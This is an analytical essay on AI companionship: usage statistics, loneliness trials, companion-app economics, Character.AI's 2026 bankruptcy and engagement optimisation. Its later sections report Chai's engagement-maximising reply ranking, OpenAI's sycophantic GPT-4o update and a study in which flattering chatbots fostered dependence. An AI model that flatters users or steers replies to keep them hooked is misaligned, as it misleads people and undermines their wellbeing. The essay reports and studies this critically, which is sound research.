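Surveys and logs can differ this much and both be right. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 100 messages a month, and 20 of them spend ten of those messages on a personal trouble. A survey would find that 20% of users turn to the chatbot for emotional support. The log would show 200 such messages out of 10,000, or 2%. If everyone sends about the same number of messages:

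share of messages = share of users × share of those users' messages on the subject

The invented figures are close to the real ones, 20% of American chatbot users in Pew's survey and 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages. The comparison is rough, because Pew asked Americans about every chatbot and the log covers ChatGPT users worldwide. Still, we can explain the gap between the real figures without assuming that people exaggerate to pollsters or that OpenAI is hiding anything.

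Reversing the formula gives an estimate of how many of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users write to it about relationships and personal matters. If those who do wrote about nothing else, they would be 1.9% of users, or 23 million people. If they spent a tenth of their messages on these subjects, they would be 19%, or 228 million.

Most of them want advice, though. On Claude, companionship and roleplay made up at most about a sixth of the affective conversations. A sixth of 23 million to 228 million people suggests that perhaps 4 to 40 million use ChatGPT for company each week. This assumes that ChatGPT's users are like Claude's in this respect and that the share hasn't changed much since 2025, and neither assumption is very safe. But the estimate shows that even a use that makes up very few conversations could involve millions of people, possibly tens of millions.

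It would also be at most about 3% of ChatGPT's users, which counts against the idea that companionship already drives the business of general-purpose assistants.

These logs don't include companion apps, where most conversations are presumably for company or play. In Pew's survey, 3% of American adults said they used Character.AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. The survey didn't cover under-18s, who probably make up a large share of Character.AI's users.

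Harari might object that companionship is the wrong thing to count, since he defined an intimate as someone we confide in and take advice from. The share of American adults who use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 10%, is closer to that definition. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, the user was asking what to do in their own life. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these conversations, and relationships 12%. The 6% isn't evidence of growth from the previous year's 2.9%, because the two figures counted different things. The researchers also couldn't tell from a transcript how seriously anybody took the advice, or whether the person came back the next day.

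### Toddlers and AI

In the interview published by The Singju Post, Harari claims that toddlers spend more time with AI than with a father, mother, brother or friend. There don't seem to be good measurements of toddlers' chatbot use, but figures for older children make the claim very hard to believe.

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of children aged 9 to 12 used AI daily, and 19% never used it. The survey defined AI broadly, including search summaries, image generators and homework tools as well as chatbots. A child who doesn't use AI every day can't be spending more time with it than with the family they live with. For Harari to be right, toddlers, who mostly can't read or type, would have to use AI far more than ten-year-olds do.

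Counting the software that picks the next video as AI strengthens Harari's claim only slightly. An earlier Common Sense Media census, published in 2025, put screen time for American children aged two to four at a little over two hours a day. A child that age is awake for perhaps twelve hours, so even if software had picked everything on the screen, that would be less than a fifth of the waking day. Harari was comparing AI with each person separately, though, and some toddlers probably do see more of a tablet than of a father who gets home at bedtime. They are much less likely to see more of it than of whoever looks after them.

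He also said that children tell AI things they tell nobody else, and some older children do. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of the teenagers who used companions said one reason was that they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family, and a third had discussed a serious matter with a companion instead of a person. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI told Common Sense Media that it sometimes understands them better than most people do. That is roughly 8% of all children aged 9 to 17.

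Even so, only 5% of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would talk to a chatbot first about their feelings or personal problems, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. Harari is right that some young people have close relationships with chatbots, but this is true of a minority of teenagers, and he applies it to toddlers in general.

### Relief on the day

People will presumably keep wanting chatbots for company only if they get something out of it. The best evidence that they do comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. One experiment randomly assigned people to spend a short time talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing in particular. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than YouTube. In another experiment, people talked to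 a companion chatbot over a week, and it kept reducing their loneliness from day to day. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

This is fairly strong evidence for immediate relief, because people were randomly assigned to use the chatbot. The comparison with YouTube somewhat weakens the sceptics' case, since it suggests that talking to a companion helps a lonely person in a way that spending the same time watching videos doesn't. But the human in the experiment was a stranger, and matching a stranger is much easier than matching a friend. Loneliness was also measured just after a pleasant chat, and it may return by the next morning.

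Anthropic similarly found that people sounded slightly more positive by the end of conversations with Claude, based on a comparison of their first three messages with their last three. Its researchers point out that people tend to open with a problem and then discuss it more neutrally, which could produce the same pattern without anybody feeling better.

### After a few weeks

In the best-known longer trial, published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two ChatGPT voices, one neutral and one more expressive. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

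On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it and loneliness can fall over a month for other reasons, such as students settling into a new term.

The differences between groups are more reliable, but small. People who had personal conversations ended up a little lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice looked better than text at first, for both loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. These results don't fit the simple idea that a more intimate chatbot makes people more dependent on it. The study may not be a strong test of that idea, though, because participants averaged only a little over five minutes a day, far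 less than the evenings that devoted Replika users spend with a companion.

A smaller 2025 trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton had a better comparison group. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, though, a trial can reliably detect only an effect of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is fairly large for ten minutes a day, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

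In December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues reported trials with about 3,500 people. They directly altered an AI model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking model best and became most attached to it. After a month of use, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, though there were signs that people wanted to keep talking to the model.

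In a 2026 trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, nearly 300 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a short daily journal entry. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, but texting the chatbot did no better than writing in the journal. New students are an unusual group, because the stranger they text might become someone to have lunch with. An isolated man of 80 might get less from a stranger's texts. But the chance that a stranger will become a friend is also a large part of what human company offers.

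These results are compatible with De Freitas's, because a chat can make someone feel better that evening without changing how lonely they are in general. None of these trials lasted much more than a month, so they can't rule out slower changes in either direction.

Temporary relief from loneliness might be the best commercial result for a company selling simulated intimacy, because it gives people a reason to come back. As Muldoon and Parke point out, a chatbot that cured loneliness would lose its customers. One that did nothing would presumably lose them sooner. The trials can't confirm that people would come back, since researchers generally recruit the participants and tell them how often to use the chatbot.

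### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot

Lonely children tend to use AI more. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of the children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness lower, at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used it.

These figures could mean that AI is making children lonely, or that lonely children turn to it more. Other answers suggest that many do. Among AI users, 45% of the lonelier children had talked to it about their feelings or problems, compared with 31% of the rest. Of the children who were often lonely, 14% would take such problems to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who were hardly ever or never lonely. Age could also be part of the explanation, because sixteen-year-olds use AI more than nine-year-olds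 and may be lonelier for unrelated reasons. These children mostly use AI for homework and entertainment, so the link between daily use and loneliness isn't really a finding about companionship.

Fang and colleagues had the same difficulty in their trial. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. This doesn't show that heavier use caused harm, because the trial randomised only the kind of chatbot and conversation people got, and they chose how long to talk. Someone whose girlfriend left in the second week would probably have talked to ChatGPT more and also been lonelier. To find out whether heavier use makes people lonelier, researchers would need to vary the amount of use at random, for instance by giving half of a group of heavy users a daily limit and seeing whether they became less lonely.

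Loneliness probably leads some people to talk to chatbots, and some of those who talk to them a great deal probably then make less effort with other people. There is decent evidence for the first claim, but the evidence for the second is mostly correlations and interviews, such as Turkle's.

### Time with other people

So far, most users don't seem to have replaced people with chatbots. Of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the companions, 13% spent about the same on each, and 6% spent more with the AI. Two-thirds of all the teenagers found talking to a companion less satisfying than talking to a friend. But a teenager who now spends ten hours a week with friends and two with a chatbot might once have spent twelve with friends, and a one-time survey wouldn't show that change.

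Pew asked adult chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their relationships with other people, and 72% said neither, 13% said they help and 15% said they hurt. Most of these people use chatbots to look things up, so one wouldn't expect much effect. The 8% who use them for companionship might, as a group, answer quite differently.

Users are a bit more positive when asked about loneliness. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 10% said talking to chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said it had made them lonelier, 45% had noticed no change, and 40% had never talked to one. Among those who had, about one in six felt less lonely and one in twelve felt lonelier. People may be poor judges of this, however, since De Freitas and colleagues found that people underestimated how much an AI companion would relieve their loneliness.

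The public is gloomier about other people's use. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans think chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for loneliness than think they mostly help. The split was 39% to 19%, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Many respondents had presumably never used a chatbot that way. Their opinion suggests that chatbot companionship carries a stigma, which matters to companies that want to sell it, but it isn't evidence of how chatbots affect lonely people.

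Whether a chatbot replaces anyone also depends on who else was available. Among people who asked Claude for personal guidance, 22% mentioned also looking for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. Some told Claude they were asking an AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. They may have had nobody else to ask, in which case the conversation took no time away from another person. The most worrying case is probably someone who could have phoned a friend but used the chatbot because it was easier. Anthropic's researchers say they can't tell from the transcripts whom people would otherwise have asked.

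## What simulated connection earns compared with advertising

AI companion apps brought in $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times what they made in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). At that quarter's pace, they would make $600 million in a year. WARC's *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026) forecasts that advertisers will spend about $1.34 trillion in 2026, more than 2,000 times as much.

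The companion figure is rough. It leaves out payments made on websites, which some of the more sexual services use because app stores restrict them. Analysts may also disagree about which apps to count. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) relays an estimate from Appfigures, which tracks app stores, of $82 million for the first half of 2025 and a little over $120 million for the whole year. If the newer estimate covers the same apps, quarterly revenue more than tripled in under a year. Probably revenue grew by less than that and the newer estimate also covers more apps. The uncertainty hardly matters for the comparison with advertising, because even if the true total were five times higher, at $3 billion a year, it would equal about 0.2% of what advertising earns.

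Companion apps are growing much faster than advertising. Twelvefold growth in three years means revenue multiplies by about 2.3 each year. If that continued and advertising grew by 10% a year, companion apps would catch up in ten to eleven years. People would then be spending over $3 trillion a year on them, about $400 for every person on Earth, so the growth will presumably slow long before that.

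General-purpose assistants earn much more than companion apps do. Assistant apps took in $4.33 billion in 2025, with ChatGPT in the lead, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming in 2025*. Nobody knows how much assistant revenue is for companionship, but a generous limit is 3%, the highest estimate above of the share of ChatGPT users who want company from it. Three percent of OpenAI's consumer revenue, which is roughly $25 billion a year, would be $750 million, more than companion apps make on phones. Even the full $25 billion would be less than 2% of what advertisers spend.

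### The collapse that Harari thought possible

In April 2023 Harari said there was a chance that the whole advertising industry would collapse "within a very short time". WARC, a marketing research firm, found that advertising grew 10% in both 2024 and 2025, and expects it to grow 11.9% in 2026. That would make it about a third larger than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

Forecasters have, if anything, underestimated advertising's growth. WPP Media, which buys advertising for large companies, expected growth of 7.1% in 2026 and raised that to 8.9% in *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026). By December it was expecting 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). WPP Media attributes the growth partly to heavy investment in AI, so AI seems to have helped the industry so far.

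Advertising growth is uneven. Rijo (2026) reports in *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3%* that social media advertising is forecast to rise 21.3% in 2026, to $394.6 billion, while television gains 1.2% and publishing loses 2.4%. Meta alone took in about $201 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from ads. Harari also said that the news industry should be terrified, which looks like a better prediction, although publishers were losing advertisers to Google and Facebook long before ChatGPT existed.

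Some people now ask chatbots what to buy, as Harari expected, and advertisers have followed them. In *TYNY June 2026 Presentation* (2026), WPP Media estimates advertising in AI-generated search at $5.1 billion for 2026 and forecasts $100 billion by 2030. The 2026 figure covers Google's AI answers and sponsored places in chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to SportzPower's *WPP Media upgrades global advertising outlook to $1.3 trillion*, and makes up 0.4% of the world's advertising.

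exchange4media's *Global ad revenue to grow 8.9% by end of 2026* (2026) reports that WPP Media also expects social media advertising to grow more slowly from 2027, partly because of competition from chatbots. So Harari may be right that chatbots will hurt the companies that now sell the most ads. But if these forecasts are right, the chatbots' owners will do it by selling ads themselves. Advertising could still collapse later, for instance if AI agents do most people's shopping and no human looks at the ads, but that would have to happen much later than Harari's words suggested.

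### What people pay other people

The evidence that people will pay for closeness is stronger when a human provides it. OnlyFans, a site where fans buy subscriptions, messages and videos from individual performers, doesn't depend on advertising. Its parent company's accounts show that fans spent about $7.2 billion there in the year to November 2024. That is 12 times the annual rate of spending on AI companion apps, but only about 0.5% of what advertisers spend.

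Much of OnlyFans' revenue comes from pornography, and the accounts can't show how much fans pay for pictures and how much for the feeling that a particular woman is writing to them. Often someone else is writing, because some performers hire agencies whose staff answer fans in the performer's name. Those fans are already paying for an imitation of closeness. If an agency replaced its staff with a chatbot, some of OnlyFans' revenue would come from simulated intimacy, possibly without the fans noticing.

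Live-streaming apps sell something similar. Viewers buy virtual gifts, the streamer receives part of the money, and the streamer usually thanks the giver by name. The analytics firm data.ai estimated in late 2023 that people had spent $10 billion inside TikTok since its launch, mostly on the coins that pay for such gifts. But these viewers are partly paying for a moment of attention from someone with thousands of other viewers, and partly showing off to the rest of the audience. A chatbot that thanks everyone in private offers neither scarce attention nor an audience. So although gift sales are good evidence that people pay for human attention, they are fairly weak evidence that people will pay as much for a chatbot's.

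People have paid for chatbots too, in smaller numbers. Reuters reported in March 2023 that Replika had 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers, and that an annual plan was about $70. If all the subscribers bought that plan, Replika was making about $17.5 million a year. One paying user in eight is a high proportion for an app that is free to start, so the people who wanted an AI companion in 2023 seem to have been quite willing to pay for it, though there weren't very many of them.

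In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added companions to its Grok assistant, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. Their revenue is harder to estimate because a Grok subscription also pays for coding, search and Grok's other features.

| Market or company | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Global advertising (WARC) | 2026, forecast | $1.34 trillion |
| Social media advertising (Rijo, from WARC) | 2026, forecast | $394.6 billion |
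| Meta's revenue | 2025 | $201 billion |
| Fans' spending on OnlyFans | Year to November 2024 | $7.2 billion |
| Advertising in AI-generated search (WPP Media) | 2026, forecast | $5.1 billion |
| AI assistant apps (EMARKETER) | 2025 | $4.33 billion |
| AI companion apps on mobile (PYMNTS) | First quarter of 2026 | $150 million |

### An hour in a feed and an hour with a companion

Totals like these are low partly because few people use companion apps. Companies deciding whether to compete for intimacy instead of attention will want to know what they would earn if people moved their hours from a video feed to a companion. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to calculate this.

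Suppose a feed shows 60 ads an hour at $8 per thousand. It earns 48 cents for each user-hour, meaning one person using it for one hour. Now suppose a companion app charges $15 a month, 3% of its users pay, and the average user, paying or not, spends 30 hours a month on it:

revenue per user-hour = share who pay × monthly price ÷ monthly hours per user

That comes to 1.5 cents, before computing costs. To match the feed, 96% of users would have to pay, or the price would have to be $480 a month if the share stayed at 3%. If users grew fonder of the companion and talked to it for twice as long, its revenue per hour would halve unless more of them subscribed.

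Real feeds earn less than the hypothetical one. Meta made about $196 billion from advertising in 2025, and roughly 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps each day. That is $56 a person for the year, or 15 cents a day. If the average person spent an hour a day on Meta's apps, Meta earned 15 cents per hour of use. If they spent two hours, it earned a little under 8 cents. Many of these people live in countries where ads are cheap, and some only open WhatsApp, which shows very few ads.

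The best figures for a companion app come from Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn account of the business by its chief executive, Colin Adams. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it brought in $5.3 million in revenue, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads. The subscription costs $9.99 a month, so about 280,000 people were paying if they all paid full price. That would be 2.3% of monthly users, close to the invented 3%.

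If all 12 million people had used the app for two hours every day, that would be 744 million hours in August, and Character.AI would have earned 0.7 cents per hour of use. More likely, the two hours is an average for people who open the app on a given day. If a quarter of the monthly users opened it each day, the app earned 2.8 cents per hour. Meta therefore earns somewhere between three and twenty times as much per hour of use.

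Companion apps seem to earn about as much from their users per hour as apps in general. People spent $167 billion on in-app purchases in 2025 and 5.3 trillion hours using apps, according to Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026). That is about 3 cents an hour, the same as Ark Invest's estimate of what companion apps earn from subscriptions. The general average is low, since many of those hours went to apps that are free to use and make their money from advertising. Still, one might have expected people to pay more than the average for something they love.

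| | Cents per user-hour |
|---|---|
| Feed, invented numbers | 48 |
| Companion app, invented numbers | 1.5 |
| Meta's apps, 2025, at one to two hours a day | 8 to 15 |
| Character.AI, August 2026, all revenue | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| Character.AI, 2026, cost of computing | 0.9 to 3.8 |
| All apps, 2025, purchases only | 3 |

The computing row is the most troubling for companion apps. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue didn't cover that even in its best month. Meta also pays for servers, but it still makes a large profit.

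### What happened to Character.AI

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Users could talk to film characters, historical figures or characters they had invented. In March 2023 investors put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 recalls that Shazeer used to describe entertainment as a $2 trillion industry of imaginary friends who don't know you exist. Unlike those friends, a chatbot appears to know that its user exists.

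Character.AI held people's attention. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, said users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, compared with 70 on Instagram and 95 on TikTok, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. But its revenue at the time was only about $30 million a year. It charged $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls with characters and hoped to reach an annual rate of $50 million by the end of 2025, PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported. By August 2026 its annual revenue rate was about $64 million, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

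On 12 October 2026 Character.ai filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises its sale. A firm called Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million for the app in November, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). It later won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court must still approve the sale.

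The investors who valued Character.AI at $1 billion and the bidder who offered $32 million were paying for different things. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hired back both founders. Around the time of the bankruptcy, Disney hired 66 of the remaining 86 staff (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). It is also paying $20 million for its own licence. That left mainly the app, its brand, its models and its users.

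Even so, the bid is low. It equals about six months of revenue, or $2.70 per monthly user, whereas Facebook agreed to pay about $42 per WhatsApp user in 2014. Buyers in a bankruptcy expect a bargain, and this app loses money. But if attachment alone made users valuable, 12 million people who talk to fictional characters for up to two hours a day should have attracted higher bids.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for the bankruptcy, without showing how much each contributed. Besides the $56.1 million for computing, it spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Together these cost about $9.5 million a month. The company's best monthly revenue was $5.3 million, so it would have lost more than $4 million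 a month even without lawsuits. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company also described the business as unsustainable apart from its legal problems.

Character.AI's finances were improving, though Koebler sees its bankruptcy as an early sign of an AI bubble bursting. Its monthly computing costs fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and $7 million in 2026, because it moved to cheaper chips and adapted open-weight models instead of developing its own. Monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Anand admitted that the company hadn't made earning money a priority before 2025. With a few more years, it might have covered its costs.

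Character.AI didn't get those years, and the lawsuits probably mattered a great deal. Losing money is normal for an AI company, even one as large as Anthropic. Such companies survive because investors keep funding them or, like Google and Meta, they have advertising profits to draw on. Lawsuits and regulators scared Character.AI's investors away, according to Rijo's account of the declaration. The company still had $59.4 million in cash around the time it filed, enough to cover about seven months of losses, which suggests that the board didn't expect anyone to provide more.

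Legal pressure also drove users away from Character.AI. Starting in October 2025, the company restricted and then ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Monthly users fell from about 20 million in 2025 to 12 million, though some may have left for other reasons. Subscription revenue doesn't seem to have been affected much, perhaps because few teenagers were paying.

There is less evidence that competitors were to blame. Appfigures counted 337 companion apps that were earning money in 2025, 128 of them launched that year. In late 2024 Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot, observed that Character.AI was struggling to attract people beyond its early audience. But if rivals had been taking its best customers, its subscription revenue would have fallen, and instead it more than quadrupled. One rival, Chai, reports annual revenue of more than $48 million, up from $20 million at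 the start of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *CHAI*. Chai may also be losing money, but its growth shows that demand for AI companions hadn't disappeared.

Character.AI needed new money because of its business model, and probably couldn't get any because of the lawsuits. The bankruptcy is decent evidence that a companion app with tens of millions of users can fail to cover its costs, but weaker evidence that a better-run app with cheaper computing and only adult users would fail too.

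### Companion apps that sell ads

Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025, and within 13 months nearly half its revenue came from ads. The Chinese company MiniMax, which runs the companion app Talkie and its Chinese version Xingye, relied on ads even more. In a draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, MiniMax reported that the two apps made $19.5 million in 2024, three-quarters of it from advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, they made $18.8 million, 60% of it from advertising. Subscription revenue more than doubled from the same months of 2024, while advertising revenue grew by 13%.

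The two companies began differently, one with subscriptions and the other mostly with ads, but now have a similar mixture. Ark Invest had estimated that ads could raise companion apps' income fivefold. Ads nearly doubled income at Character.AI and quadrupled it for Talkie and Xingye in 2024, so Ark's estimate looks optimistic but not ridiculous.

These ads are much like the ones in any free game. Character.AI worked with advertising networks, which fill the space in many different apps, and MiniMax's advertisers pay when someone sees or clicks on an ad. Advertisers were buying attention, and nothing in either company's figures suggests that they pay extra because the user is fond of the character on the screen. Character.AI earned somewhere between 0.3 and 1.3 cents an hour from ads, far less than Meta. It may have shown fewer ads, since interrupting a love scene with one could drive users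 away. Some brands may also prefer not to appear beside a chatbot that bereaved parents are suing over.

Companion app companies also buy attention to attract new users. MiniMax spent $85 million on promotion in 2024, nearly four times the revenue of all its consumer apps. Most of that revenue came from its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye. Chai told Pulse 2.0 that it expected to earn back the cost of winning a user in just under a year.

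MiniMax has since grown in other directions. In the first nine months of 2025, after paying for computing and app stores' commissions, it kept about 5 cents of each dollar from its consumer apps, compared with 69 cents from its services for businesses and developers. The consumer apps include a video generator that is expensive to run, so Talkie's own margin may be better. But Talkie and Xingye's share of the company's revenue fell from 64% in 2024 to 35% in those nine months. By June 2026, MiniMax had more than a million business and developer customers, and investors valued it at about $33.6 billion, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Those investors presumably weren't paying mainly for the companions.

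### Conversations that improve the ads elsewhere

A company that already owns a feed can earn money from a chatbot without charging for it or putting ads in it. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. The change didn't initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. OpenAI has no feed to send people back to, so it sells ad space below ChatGPT's answers.

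If what people tell Meta's chatbot made Meta's ads 1% more valuable, which is a guess, it would be worth about $2 billion a year to Meta on 2025 figures. That is over three times what all the companion apps are making on phones. Most of Meta's users wouldn't need to feel anything for the chatbot, and nobody would have to subscribe. Simulated intimacy is unlikely to become a big industry of its own at the largest technology companies, perhaps mainly because they can make more by using what people reveal to the chatbots in their existing businesses.

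Intimacy may account for little of that, because people also discuss things like hiking boots with shop assistants. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health or ethnic origin to choose ads. If it keeps to that, much of what a person would tell only a close friend is worth nothing to its advertisers, although the list doesn't cover a failing marriage.

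## Whether attachment keeps people using a product

A companion app that earns a cent or two an hour needs its users to stay for a long time, and its engineers can test which replies bring them back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how Chai Research ran such tests on its companion app, Chai. The chatbot is long out of date, but the paper is unusually open about the method and results.

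### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Developers often train chatbots by paying people to rank replies. Chai's engineers thought this was slow and expensive, and that raters would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was. Chai's users were already supplying that information for free, because each of them either answered a message or stopped. The method had four steps:

1. Engineers collected 50 million chatbot replies with the conversations leading up to them. They labelled a reply a success if the user kept writing afterwards, and a failure if the conversation soon ended.
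2. They trained a small language model on millions of these examples to estimate how likely a new reply was to succeed.
3. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies.
4. The small model scored all four, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Suppose a woman has been complaining about her sister and then writes that she's tired. The scoring model might give "Sleep well" a 60% chance of getting an answer and "Is it your sister again?" a 90% chance, so she sees only the question. The software picks the kind of reply that kept earlier users writing, which could be sympathy or a cliffhanger, even if nobody told it to be caring or to keep her up.

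The engineers tried a second label, counting each press of Chai's button for requesting a different reply as a failure. They then gave groups of new users different versions of the app for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose app had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
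| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version trained only to keep conversations going produced the longest conversations, but it was the worst of the three at bringing people back a month later. Training the model to avoid replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as training it only to keep them going. These changes are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have kept 13.

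So an app that sells ads by the view and an app that sells subscriptions might train different chatbots from the same data. Neither would necessarily be training for intimacy, though, because none of Chai's labels measured how users felt about the chatbot. People may reject a reply because it is cold, but also because it is muddled or doesn't fit the story so far. Conversations also became 3% shorter when the engineers added a one-second delay, which presumably didn't change how fond users were of the character.

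Better replies also cost more to produce. Drafting sixteen candidates for each reply instead of four made conversations about 14% longer but roughly quadrupled the computing needed, and the engineers stayed with four.

### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI has described its more recent methods, though without results as detailed as Chai's. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests an updated model on a small number of users before release and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and their "usage patterns".

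OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares more about whether people got what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also introduced pop-up reminders suggesting a break during long sessions. But the same post says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful, and that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul".

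OpenAI was therefore playing down time spent while watching retention closely, which makes sense for a company that gets most of its revenue from subscriptions. The break reminders are a real but mild concession, because users can dismiss them by pressing "Keep chatting". OpenAI gave no figure for how many people stop when they see one.

Some companies have given up more. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s and lost users. Character.AI was under legal pressure, so its decision is weak evidence about what companion apps do without that pressure. Anthropic's choice is better evidence that a company can choose to forgo some user attachment, but Anthropic earns most of its money from people using Claude for work and doesn't need revenue from romantic roleplay.

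### Flattery as a side effect

Training on users' approval can make a chatbot flatter people even if no one at the company wants it to. OpenAI discovered this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

In this kind of training, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training software makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI combines several ratings, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update it added a rating based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so adding this rating seems sensible, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the effect of the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy.

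The people who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. After the release on 24 and 25 April, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on its community forum).

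Engineers trying to build intimacy could aim to raise measures such as user approval, and OpenAI's April update shows how doing so could produce a more ingratiating chatbot. The update is weaker evidence that flattery is profitable, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and no one can know whether users would have tired of it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the appeal of flattery more directly. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one more likely to disagree. Those who used the sycophantic one became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Flattery may therefore benefit the company while harming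 the user. But the experiment measured intentions after one conversation, and people don't always act on their intentions.

Warmth seems to lose some of its appeal over time. In their month-long trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a chatbot that sought a relationship with versions that avoided one. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. A company that chooses between two models after a few days of ratings will therefore tend to overestimate how much people will like the warmer one later.

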